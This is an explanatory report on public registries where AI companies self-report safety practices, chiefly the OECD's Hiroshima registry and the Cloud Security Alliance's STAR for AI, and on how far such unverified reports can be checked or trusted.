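# Public registries of self-reported AI safety practices, and how far unverified reports can be trusted

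## What is a registry of self-reported AI safety practices?

A registry of self-reported artificial intelligence (AI) safety practices is a public collection of entries in which organisations that build or sell AI describe how they keep it safe. The organisations answer a shared set of questions, and another body publishes their entries. Two registries matter most for this report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework, or the Hiroshima registry for short, which grew out of work by the G7 group of large advanced economies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for the security of online computing services, runs STAR for AI. Companies enter it by filling in a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, and their entries appear in the Alliance's public STAR Registry.

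By late November 2026 the OECD's public list held 60 reports, 35 of them from that year. The organisations that filed them range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. In a disclaimer above the list, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content organisations submit before publishing it.

The Hiroshima registry and several of the duties that resemble it grew out of voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the White House, including "transparency reports" on what their systems can and cannot do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White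 House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 also produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The registry opened in February 2025 with questions built around the code's 11 actions. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Signatories also agreed to explain "how, if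 at all," outsiders take part in assessing those risks, so a company with no outside checks can comply by saying that it has none.

### Reports, attestations, verification and audits

A self-report is an organisation's statement about its own practices. For example, a developer makes a self-report when it writes "we hire outside experts to attack our models", and the statement is still a self-report after an inspector confirms it.

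In registries of this kind, an attestation is the filer's formal declaration that its report is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* makes one a condition of filing. An attested report can still be wrong, because a manager who has received a mistaken account from the engineers can sign in good faith. Auditors use the same word for something stronger. A "SOC 2 attestation", which software buyers often request, is an auditor's opinion on a company's controls. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary, covers both uses and distinguishes them by who issues the statement. It calls an organisation's statement about itself a "declaration" and an independent body's statement a "certification". The word "attested" in a sales document could refer to either, so its meaning depends on who made the statement.

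Verification means checking a report's substance against evidence from outside the report, as when an inspector reads the dated logs of the safety tests that a company says it ran. The OECD uses the word more loosely. Its Secretariat undertakes to "verify" that the filer is in an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but says it will not verify the substance. A filer can therefore pass this completeness check with untrue answers.

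A third-party audit is verification against stated criteria by an organisation independent of the filer. For example, an outside firm might compare a developer's records, clause by clause, with the developer's published safety framework. Independent here means free from the filer's control. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its direction counts as the company checking itself. The vocabulary also excludes a customer who inspects a supplier, because the customer has an interest in using the product.

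Audits also differ in how much they rely on the company's own account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for developers of the most capable systems. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible, so a reader learns rather little from the word "audited" alone.

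### Four things a check can establish

Suppose a company reports that "we test models for dangerous capabilities before release", such as the ability to give useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A check could confirm that the report came from that company, that the form is complete, that the company does this testing, or that the testing reduces risk. Each of these requires different evidence, and confirming one is not evidence for the next.

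Verifying a filer's identity requires an entry in a company register and proof that the person who filed had authority to do so. This can be difficult because large developers consist of several legal entities. OpenAI appears in the Hiroshima registry as "OpenAI" in 2025 and as "OpenAI Opco, LLC" in 2026. The exact name matters if anyone later wants to hold the filer to the claim. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that ordinary company registration makes a corporation visible and open to lawsuits. The OECD's eligibility rule covers only the organisation's country, and filers confirm their own authority to speak for the organisation.

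Checking a report for completeness requires only the form itself. The checker confirms that the box on testing contains an answer and that any link to a safety framework opens, which takes no knowledge of AI. The check still has some value because every company is asked the same questions, which makes omissions easy to see. A company that does no testing can leave the subject off its own website, but on a shared form it must leave the box blank, admit that it does no testing or write something false.

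A verifier needs evidence from outside the report to show that the testing took place. Useful evidence would be test logs dated before the release, records that the version tested was the version shipped, minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. The verifier also has to establish first which tests the claim refers to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Amazon's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and the automation of AI research. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Both companies could truthfully file the sample sentence while referring to almost entirely different tests.

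Much of this evidence is confidential. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Logs can show whether a company tested its past releases, but the claim "We test" also covers future ones. The ISO/IEC vocabulary applies verification to claims about events that have already occurred, while claims about future use can be confirmed only as plausible.

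The hardest thing to show is that the testing reduces risk. A company may test faithfully but with methods too weak to find what the model can do, such as asking a question once without the tools or persistence of a determined user. Or it may find a dangerous capability and release the model anyway. METR found commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities in seven of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting a release in nine. A verifier would want similar results from independent testers using their own methods, examples of bad results that delayed a release or led to new safeguards, and a record of what happened after the model's public release.

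Brundage and colleagues cite testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States that found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing can lead developers to fix particular faults, but it supports the sample sentence only indirectly, because the companies did not run the tests themselves.

An audit against a company's own framework checks whether the company does what it wrote down, even if what it wrote down is weak. Passing it therefore doesn't establish how risky the company's practices are. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its practices against regulations and industry best practice.

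### System cards, indexes and government registers

Much of what developers publish about safety never enters a registry. A system card is a developer's own report on one model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Developers usually publish these cards on their websites, along with safety frameworks and general pages on responsible AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists system cards among the existing ways of documenting a model, and notes that leading developers already publish some of this material. A developer decides what its system card covers, whereas a registry's keeper sets the questions for every filer. A registry entry also tends to describe an organisation rather than a single model. These differences don't make the entry more trustworthy, because system cards often cite tests by outsiders, some of whom had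 access to non-public information. A good card can therefore contain more verified material than a registry entry that links to it.

Outsiders also publish indexes that grade companies, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The grader sets the criteria and the scores, and companies don't write their own entries as they do in a registry. But a grader without inside access has to work from public material, much of which the companies wrote, so its index also relies partly on self-reports.

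"Registry" can also refer to a proposed government record of AI models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) objected that policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose. It proposed that each country register models near or slightly above the capability of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time (many models have since passed that threshold). The law would require developers to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence to a secure government office, but they would keep the model itself. Deceptive or inadequate filings would bring penalties, at the least removal from the register. It would be unlawful for developers or customers to use an unregistered model, so a developer whose model was removed would lose its market.

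McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in detail a year later. Under their plan, developers register a model before they deploy it, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry covers computing power, training data, security, monitoring after release, and the methods and results of any evaluations the developer has run. Fines scale with turnover. The public can see only whether a model is registered. The plan requires no licence and no particular safety test, because McKernon and colleagues judged in 2024 that such tests were still immature.

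Both proposals would still rely on self-reports. They would add a legal duty to report, a penalty, and a government reader with the power to ask for more, but the public could not read the reports. A journalist or former employee can read an entry in the Hiroshima registry and contradict it, which nobody outside government could do with a confidential file. However, such a file could include test results too sensitive to publish, such as those that would help someone misuse the model. McKernon and colleagues mention a stricter precedent in the United States, the federal register of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, where inspectors confirm what the laboratories disclose. Their own plan for AI relies mainly on fines and exclusion from the market.

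A few governments already require less detailed filings. China's algorithm registry, announced in 2021, collects basic details and a self-assessment from providers of algorithms that generate content or can sway public opinion. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as those used in education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. McKernon and colleagues describe this database as mainly a contact directory. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A California law, SB 53, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their own websites and comply with it.

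| Registry or duty | Who runs it | Voluntary? | What it covers | Who can read it | Checks on the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima registry | OECD | Yes | An organisation's practices under the G7 code | Anyone | Filer's country, completeness and links; not substance |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | AI services, through the AI-CAIQ | Anyone | Depend on the level of the entry |
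| Seoul commitments | No central keeper; each signatory publishes | Yes | Safety frameworks for severe risks | Anyone, apart from sensitive details | None built in; signatories explain any role for outsiders |
| California's SB 53 | State law; each developer publishes | No, for large frontier developers | Safety frameworks for frontier models | Anyone | None in the publishing duty itself |
| EU high-risk database | European Union | No, once the duties apply | Mainly contact details for high-risk systems | Mostly public | Safety requirements sit elsewhere in the Act |
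| China's algorithm registry | Chinese government | No | Basic details and a self-assessment | Partly public | Provider assesses itself |

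## How does the OECD's Hiroshima registry work, and what do its reports say?

To enter the Hiroshima registry, an organisation completes a form on the OECD's website, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first round of reports for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to their paper, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a filer must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The filer must also develop or deploy "advanced AI systems", which the OECD defines broadly enough to include any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A bank's fraud detector would seem to qualify. The registry therefore includes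 a preparatory school and a transport operator as well as the developers of the most capable models.

The questions fall under seven themes, which together cover the 11 actions in the G7 code:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing systems and data;
3. publishing information about advanced AI systems;
4. governing the organisation and handling incidents;
5. telling users when they are dealing with AI or with content that AI generated;
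6. investing in safety research;
7. advancing "human and global interests", such as digital literacy and the United Nations' development goals.

Every filer attests to its answers. On the first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, it does this by ticking a box at the end beside a sentence that begins "By submitting this survey, we confirm that the information provided is accurate and truthful". The rest of the sentence limits the promise to what the filer knows when it submits the form. The Word version has no space for the name or position of the person who ticks the box, so readers can't tell how senior that person is.

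The OECD Secretariat then checks that the report is complete, a test a filer can pass while providing fairly little information. Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations in the first round marked multiple questions "not applicable", and the OECD still published those organisations' reports. The OECD's rules also allow it to request supporting information that it will not publish, or extra submissions between annual reports. In principle, it could use these powers to examine the evidence behind a report, although its policy is not to assess substance.

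Reports can wait at least three months to be published. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports at once that organisations had submitted between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management* (2026).

Organisations that commit to the G7 code and complete the form also appear, with their logos, on the OECD's page for its HAIP Brand. The OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices or systems nor certifies that it complies with the code, though a customer could easily mistake the logo for a seal of approval. The OECD has also distanced itself further from the reports. In March 2026 it described filers as "responsible for ensuring the accuracy" of their information. By November it called them "solely responsible" for the content and had added that it does not review or screen submissions. The completeness check is still consistent with that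 statement, because counting answers and opening links does not amount to reviewing content.

### Renewal and delisting

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country, goes more than a year without completing the form again, or fails to answer a request for an extra submission in time. It may also remove an organisation that has acted inconsistently with its own report or supplied information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge.

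Only the ground for delisting that covers conduct and accuracy concerns the truth of a report, and the OECD has no evident way to apply it. The Secretariat does not look for such cases. The rules do not provide for an investigator, a complaints procedure or a standard of proof, so the finding would have to come from somebody else, such as a court, a journalist or a former employee. Even then, the OECD "may" delist the organisation but does not have to.

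The renewal rule is easier to test because the public list shows dates. Of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025, 16 had apparently filed again by 30 November 2026. Only Hitachi and Infosys did so within 12 months. The other 14 had all filed their 2025 reports by April of that year, and the OECD received none of their new ones before June 2026. The remaining nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had gone more than 12 months without filing again, and their old reports were still on the list.

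The OECD is partly responsible for this. It launched the new form on 28 May 2026, when most of the first filers had already passed a year since filing, and few organisations would complete an old form weeks before a new one replaced it. The OECD has also softened its language. Under its rules, filers "must" complete the form annually, but at the launch the OECD (2026) wrote that organisations "are invited to update their reports annually".

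No delisting appears to have become public. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, counted 25 organisations with published reports on 4 May 2026 in its *Hiroshima AI Process*. All 25 reports were still on the OECD's list in late November. But delisting applies to the brand page, so an organisation could lose its place there while its old report stays up.

These rules are probably all still in force, though the OECD probably does not enforce the 12-month renewal rule strictly. The OECD showed the same filing requirements and completeness check in June 2026 as in September 2025, so these were still in place at least a few days after the new form launched. However, its November 2026 list page omits the completeness check, the 12-month rule and the grounds for delisting, though it repeats the disclaimers about endorsement and certification.

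### Which developers have filed

The largest American developers make up a small share of the filers but account for much of the registry's interest. Their participation looks like this:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, up to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Filed | Filed |
| Google | Filed | Apparently filed |
| Amazon | Filed | Not filed, despite a pledge |
| AI21 | Filed | Not filed |
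| Cohere | Not filed | Filed |
| Mistral AI | Not filed | Not filed, despite a pledge |
| Meta, xAI | Not filed | Not filed |

Five of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 filed reports in 2025, but Meta and Inflection did not. No filer in either year lists China as its country, so the registry has no reports from the Chinese developers of leading open models.

When version 2.0 opened, the OECD announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, but only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Others may follow, since the OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis, a deadline it extended from 1 September 2026. Political encouragement seems to matter, since ten of the 35 reports from 2026 came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch,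 and no French organisation filed in 2025.

AI companies also helped to shape the questions. According to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, the first version was "informed by leading AI developers". Microsoft says it worked in the task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. The companies' involvement probably made the form more practical to complete, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the original task force had filed a report.

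### What the first reports contain

Version 1 had 39 questions, between two and eight under each theme, and nearly all took free-text answers. The OECD set no length limit and let each filer decide whether to write about one model, the whole company or both. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025. They also surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers, members of civil society groups, and practitioners at major developers and deployers. They examined what the filers wrote but did not test whether it was true.

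Nine of the 24 filers were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, with one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten employees. The group included developers of large general-purpose models, telecommunications operators, consultancies and data service providers.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, but the table of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled shows that length is a poor guide to how much a company discloses. Microsoft's report was the longest. The second longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company that marked multiple sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, filed 22 pages, while Anthropic filed ten.

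The filers also differed in what they described. Thirteen reported on company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote chiefly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took some other approach. A reader comparing how two companies test their systems may therefore find that one describes a corporate policy and the other a single product. Bogen and colleagues attribute this to the form's flexibility, which let very different organisations take part. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), Hersey, of the regulatory news service MLex, also attributes part of the wide variation to the form's lack of structure, and notes that many filers cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach.

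About a third of the reports made extensive use of links to outside pages. Some filers used links to add detail to their answers, while others gave a link with no real answer. Larger companies, which have more published material, relied on links more heavily, and small ones tended to write their answers out. In about a third of the reports, filers also referred readers to their own earlier answers. Links save a company from maintaining the same text in several places. But even if the linked pages are excellent, their owners can rewrite them at any time, so a reader cannot reliably see what a company reported in a given year or how its practices have changed since.

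Bogen and colleagues noticed that developers of the most capable models sometimes gave less detail than smaller filers, even though the larger companies have the staff to answer in detail and face the most public scrutiny. Some of them wrote at length about policies and institutions but were vague about how the policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that referred readers elsewhere. Smaller developers often gave detailed answers about testing, where they had technical strengths, but said little about governance. A few used the report partly as advertising.

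Most organisations described their governance without clearly separating measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out. A sentence such as "our review board assesses high-risk systems" might describe a board that has met monthly for years or one the company hopes to set up. The organisations also gave few numbers. They described red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find harmful behaviour, but rarely included error rates or benchmark results from which a reader could judge whether the testing worked.

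The reports are broad partly because many of the questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which a filer can answer with a yes and a general remark. When asked about privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had privacy policies but seldom explained how they remove personal details from training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that the OECD designed the form to document and compare approaches, not to evaluate how well they work, so broad descriptions were a natural result.

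About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. They answered between 8 and 20 mostly open-ended questions, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. Awareness in the wider industry is probably lower, since the survey covered only people who could be reached and chose to reply.

### Two answers to the same question

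Question 1c on the version 1 form asks filers to describe how they test whether a model or system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it in April 2025.

In five paragraphs, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's use of human and automated red-teaming and a network of outside experts, gives figures for the testing of its model GPT-4o, and names four outside bodies the company had worked with. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has one sentence in the same place, which directs readers to a section on internal and external risk assessments in the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's own website.

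A reader without inside access could check some of this, though not much:

| Filer | Claim | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its red-teaming is "rigorous" | Nothing, because the answer sets no standard of rigour |
| OpenAI | More than 100 outside red-teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before launch | Whether OpenAI's system card gives the same figures; a tester could also dispute them |
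| OpenAI | These testers had access to versions of the model for several months before release | Little, unless testers come forward |
| OpenAI | It worked with the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo, an independent testing organisation | A good deal, because each body can confirm or deny it |
| OpenAI | Red-team assessments "may also be carried out periodically" | Nothing, because the sentence would be true if none took place |
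| OpenAI | Outside researchers can report flaws for a reward | Whether the reward programme is open |
| Anthropic | A section of its Transparency Hub describes its testing | Whether the section exists now; its content in April 2025 only from an archived copy |

The most valuable part of OpenAI's answer is the list of outside testers. A false claim about METR or a government institute would be risky, since either could expose it. OpenAI also specified which tests Apollo and METR had run on o1, another of its models, and linked to the system card that reports them. The GPT-4o figures are precise enough to be proved wrong, which makes them more useful, but the document that supports them is also OpenAI's own. They describe a model released in May 2024, almost a year before the filing, and don't show that later models received the same treatment.

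Anthropic may well describe its tests more fully on its own website than OpenAI did on the form, so its answer is not evidence of weaker testing. But the registry entry commits Anthropic to very little. Of its 39 answers, 36 refer the reader to the Transparency Hub for all or part of their content. In the PDF copy of the report (Anthropic, 2025), most of these references link to the same live page on the company's website. If that page changes, readers of the registry cannot tell which text Anthropic's attestation covered.

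Neither company explained how it uses test results to decide whether a model may proceed, which was the harder part of the question. OpenAI came closer in its answer to question 1a, where it said that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before development continues. But it did not report what scores particular models received, who decided that the safeguards were sufficient, or whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.

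### How the OECD interprets the reports

The OECD's analyses depend entirely on accounts like these. Its first, from September 2025, covered 20 reports, and the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises ten findings from it. (Later OECD pages say 25, but only 20 of that year's 25 reports had been published by then.) Filers described several layers of safeguards, such as secure testing environments and staged releases, and many reported adversarial testing. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish system cards or similar documents, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society, and developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

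In several places the summary presents what organisations reported as what they do. One finding is that "Investment in AI safety is growing". A single round of reports could not establish this even if they were entirely accurate, because there was no earlier round to compare it with. The OECD also says the reports demonstrate a practical implementation of the G7 code, but they show only that 20 organisations wrote about implementing it.

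Findings that reflect badly on the organisations that filed reports deserve more credence, because a company gains nothing by inventing a shortcoming. Most organisations reported telling users about AI through policies and product design. Few had gone far with technical means of tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and larger firms were still running pilots. Contact with civil society was less developed than contact with universities and governments. When several companies admit to the same shortcoming, it is probably real, but it may be more common than the reports show because other companies may not have disclosed it.

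Version 2.0 of the form, which the OECD tested with organisations from seven countries, responds to several complaints about the first. The OECD now invites reports from companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and filers begin by stating whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI. Many questions have checkboxes, usually followed by a free-text field. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has separate boxes for internal red-teaming, independent third-party red-teaming, public benchmarks and incident reports, among others, under its question about identifying risks. A reader can now count how many filers claim each practice. The free-text questions are also more specific. In one, filers explain who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person needs, and which safeguards must be in place first. A good answer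 would include much of what OpenAI and Anthropic left out in 2025.

But a filer has to disclose even less to tick a box than to write a sentence. An organisation that ticks the box for independent red-teaming must state whether a national AI safety institute took part, but need not give the tester's name, the date or the model. The lists on risk identification and secure testing have no separate box for measures that are only planned or on trial, which leaves that ambiguity from version 1 in place. Filers can name the metrics they use without giving the results. Some boxes contain claims that no one could inspect as a practice. Under copyright, for example, a filer can tick that its training makes "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data", which is a contested legal argument.

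The OECD's first figures from version 2.0 concern AI agents, systems that take actions with some autonomy, for instance by using software tools. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a blog post of 1 December, draws on the 31 reports submitted between June and September. Twenty-six of the organisations reported that they build or deploy agents. Of those 26:

- 20 (77 per cent) reported specific practices to identify the risks of agents;
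- 16 described how they address agents in managing risk over a system's lifetime;
- 8 (31 per cent) described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to.

One of these eight, a firm with fewer than ten employees, assesses each AI tool for what it "could do without human action".

Fewer organisations report a practice the more demanding it is. The figures are counts of organisations that claim a practice, among those that volunteered to report, so they don't show that 77 per cent of companies with agents control the risks, or even that these 20 do. Some of the other 18 organisations may have assessed the whole system without mentioning it. The six that reported no specific practice for identifying agents' risks may be more informative, because the form now asks about agents directly and they could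 easily have claimed one.

In its November post, the OECD said the new format lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. Readers can use the tick boxes to count these organisations, but they still have only each organisation's own description of how it carries out the practice.

### Why organisations file, and the dispute over scores

Nobody has to file, and a detailed report takes work. Researchers at the University of Tokyo asked 11 of the first 19 filers why they did it. The group consisted mainly of Japanese companies and included four American ones, according to Bogen and colleagues. In a post on the OECD's website, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the Tokyo researchers sort the motives by the audience that each company had in mind:

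- Some wrote for international bodies such as the OECD and the G7, to be visible in AI governance and show that they follow shared norms.
- Some wrote for governments and regulators, to gain their trust and influence future rules.
- Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for clients and partners, to clarify contracts and responsibility for risks.
- Some addressed the general public, including students looking for jobs, and wanted to present an ethical brand.
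- Others wrote for their own employees, to build a common understanding of how the company governs AI.

Many of the companies found the preparation as valuable as the published report, because staff in different departments had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. This benefit is plausible, and it does not depend on anyone outside reading the report. But it requires only an honest internal exercise, so a company could gain it and still publish a flattering summary. A company that reports to influence outsiders has a reason to look good, but not necessarily to be accurate. Because the researchers interviewed only organisations that had filed, the interviews cannot show why Meta, xAI and others did not.

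In June 2025 the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports at a meeting in Tokyo, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from filing and lead them to write reports for show. The OECD recorded the same objection in its analysis that September, along with the argument that a ranking could penalise honesty. The Tokyo researchers favoured recognising effort. They suggested a logo for participants, a shared glossary and an annual summit, and wrote that any evaluation should be qualitative and sensitive to context.

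Scoring companies on reported practices that nobody verifies creates a serious risk of rewarding dishonesty. Suppose two companies have no independent testing, and one admits it while the other claims to have it. The company that lied scores higher, and the next year the honest one has a reason to lie too, or to stop filing. Because the registry is voluntary, the OECD has little to offer a company that would rather leave than come last.

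There is also a good case for scores. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies seeking a better reputation may see little point in filing if outsiders cannot tell strong practices from weak ones. They add that companies may resist comparison when it would expose gaps in their practices, so the filers' objections should be treated with some caution. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, an article in Tech Policy Press, also objects to the lack of any evaluation. It calls on the G7 to press governments to make reporting mandatory, which would at least remove companies' option to leave the registry.

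Much of the dispute is about what the score would measure. Unlike safety practices, the quality of disclosure can be scored without verification, because a reader can tell from the text alone whether a filer answered the question on the form, named its outside testers, dated its examples and separated plans from current practice. An answer such as "We do not yet use independent testers, and plan to start next year" would score well, so companies would not lose marks for candour in the way that the objectors feared. A disclosure score could still mislead a customer who took it for a safety rating. For example, OpenAI's answer on testing would score much higher than Anthropic's, although there is no way to tell from the two answers which company tests its models better.

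## How does the Cloud Security Alliance's registry treat self-assessments?

Unlike the OECD, the Cloud Security Alliance scores self-reports. A company that enters STAR for AI can have a language model grade its answers and, if it passes, display a badge. It can also file without a grade or add the results of an outside audit. All entries appear in the same registry, so customers need to know what the labels mean to tell how much of an entry anyone has checked.

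The registry, STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), began with cloud services. Each large customer would send its suppliers its own security questionnaire, so suppliers answered much the same questions repeatedly. STAR lets a supplier publish one set of answers for everybody (Security Boulevard, *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does*, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) extended the programme to AI services on 23 October 2025.

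### From a control to a published entry

STAR for AI is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Controls are the policies, procedures and technical measures that a company uses to run AI securely and responsibly. The matrix draws on the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, on government frameworks and on two international standards, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025). The standards are ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which does the same for managing AI.

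The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), released on 23 June, turns the controls into yes-or-no questions and gives filers a section to justify their answers and provide evidence. Because the questions cover each control, a filer probably answers more than 200, compared with 39 broader ones on the first Hiroshima form. Narrow questions leave less room for general remarks, although a "Yes" without explanation can be just as uninformative.

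One of the Alliance's sample controls is "Establish audit policies", and a sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" If a company answers "Yes" and adds that it follows industry best practice, a customer learns almost nothing. A more useful answer would be "Yes. Our head of security reviews the audit policy every March, and in 2026 she added a check on model updates." This gives the customer a person, a date and a change to ask about, but the review may still never have happened. To confirm the review, a verifier would need to see the dated versions of the policy and talk to the head of security.

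The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) says that filers may answer "Yes" for a control with minor gaps if they document the gaps with a plan and a target date for fixing them. A company whose annual review ran two months late could therefore answer "Yes" and explain the delay. This rule is sensible because it makes gaps easier to admit, and a dated plan is more useful than the vague mixture of plans and current practice in many Hiroshima reports. But anyone who only counts the "Yes" answers will overestimate how many controls are fully in place, even if filers answer honestly.

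The company then submits the form, and the Alliance publishes an entry for the service. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) is a typical basic entry. AI Hub is a product of OneShield, whose software handles insurance policies, claims and billing. The entry is labelled "STAR for AI Level 1" and gives the version number of the questionnaire (1.0.2) and the date, 3 November 2025. OneShield assessed itself on every control on that form, including the audit policy.

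### What each level establishes

The levels differ in who has examined the company, and in what that examiner looked at:

| Entry | Who examines what | What a customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | No outside auditor examines the answers | The company has made these claims in public |
| Level 1 with the Valid-AI-ted badge | A language model scores the text of the answers | The answers are complete and clear enough to pass |
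| Level 2, through ISO/IEC 42001 | The model scores the answers; a certification body audits the management of AI | The company also has a working system for managing AI |
| Level 2, through ISO/IEC 27001 | The model scores the answers; a certification body audits the management of information security | The company also has a working system for managing security |
| Level 2, through both standards | The model scores the answers; certification covers both systems | The company has both systems |
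| Level 2, through SOC 2 | The model scores the answers; an auditor gives an opinion on the company's controls | An auditor has examined the controls named in the opinion |
| Partner entry | Another scheme issues a certificate under its own rules | Only what that scheme tests |

The Cloud Security Alliance's wording blurs the line between self-assessment and audit. Its programme page, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, describes the badge route as "without a third-party audit", yet lists a "STAR for AI Level 1 certification" among what a company receives for completing it. In ISO/IEC terms, such an entry is still a declaration, even if a language model scores it highly.

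Zensai tells customers that STAR is "a rigorous third-party assessment". That description fits Level 2 fairly well, but Zensai's cloud service has a Level 1 listing, which is a self-assessment.

Level 2 is harder to interpret because its requirements have changed. When it opened in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a passing score from Valid-AI-ted. The certificate is real outside evidence, because an accredited certification body had audited how the company managed AI. But the company submitted the questionnaire separately, and the Alliance did not list having the certification body check the answers as a requirement. The body may well have looked at the audit policy during its own work, but a more technical answer, such as one on protecting a model from tampering, could rest on the company's own statement and the language model's score.

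According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, companies can now reach Level 2 through the four audit routes in the table, each of which still requires a passing AI-CAIQ. The Cloud Security Alliance also says the ISO/IEC 42001 route shows that additional AI controls "are implemented and assessed", which suggests that auditors now examine some of the AI controls directly. Coalfire, which sells these audits, describes the SOC 2 route similarly in *Preparing for STAR Attestation in AI* ("attestation" means the auditor's opinion), saying that the auditor applies AI-specific criteria on top of the usual ones. If auditors do test the AI controls one by one, Level 2 is much stronger than it was at launch.

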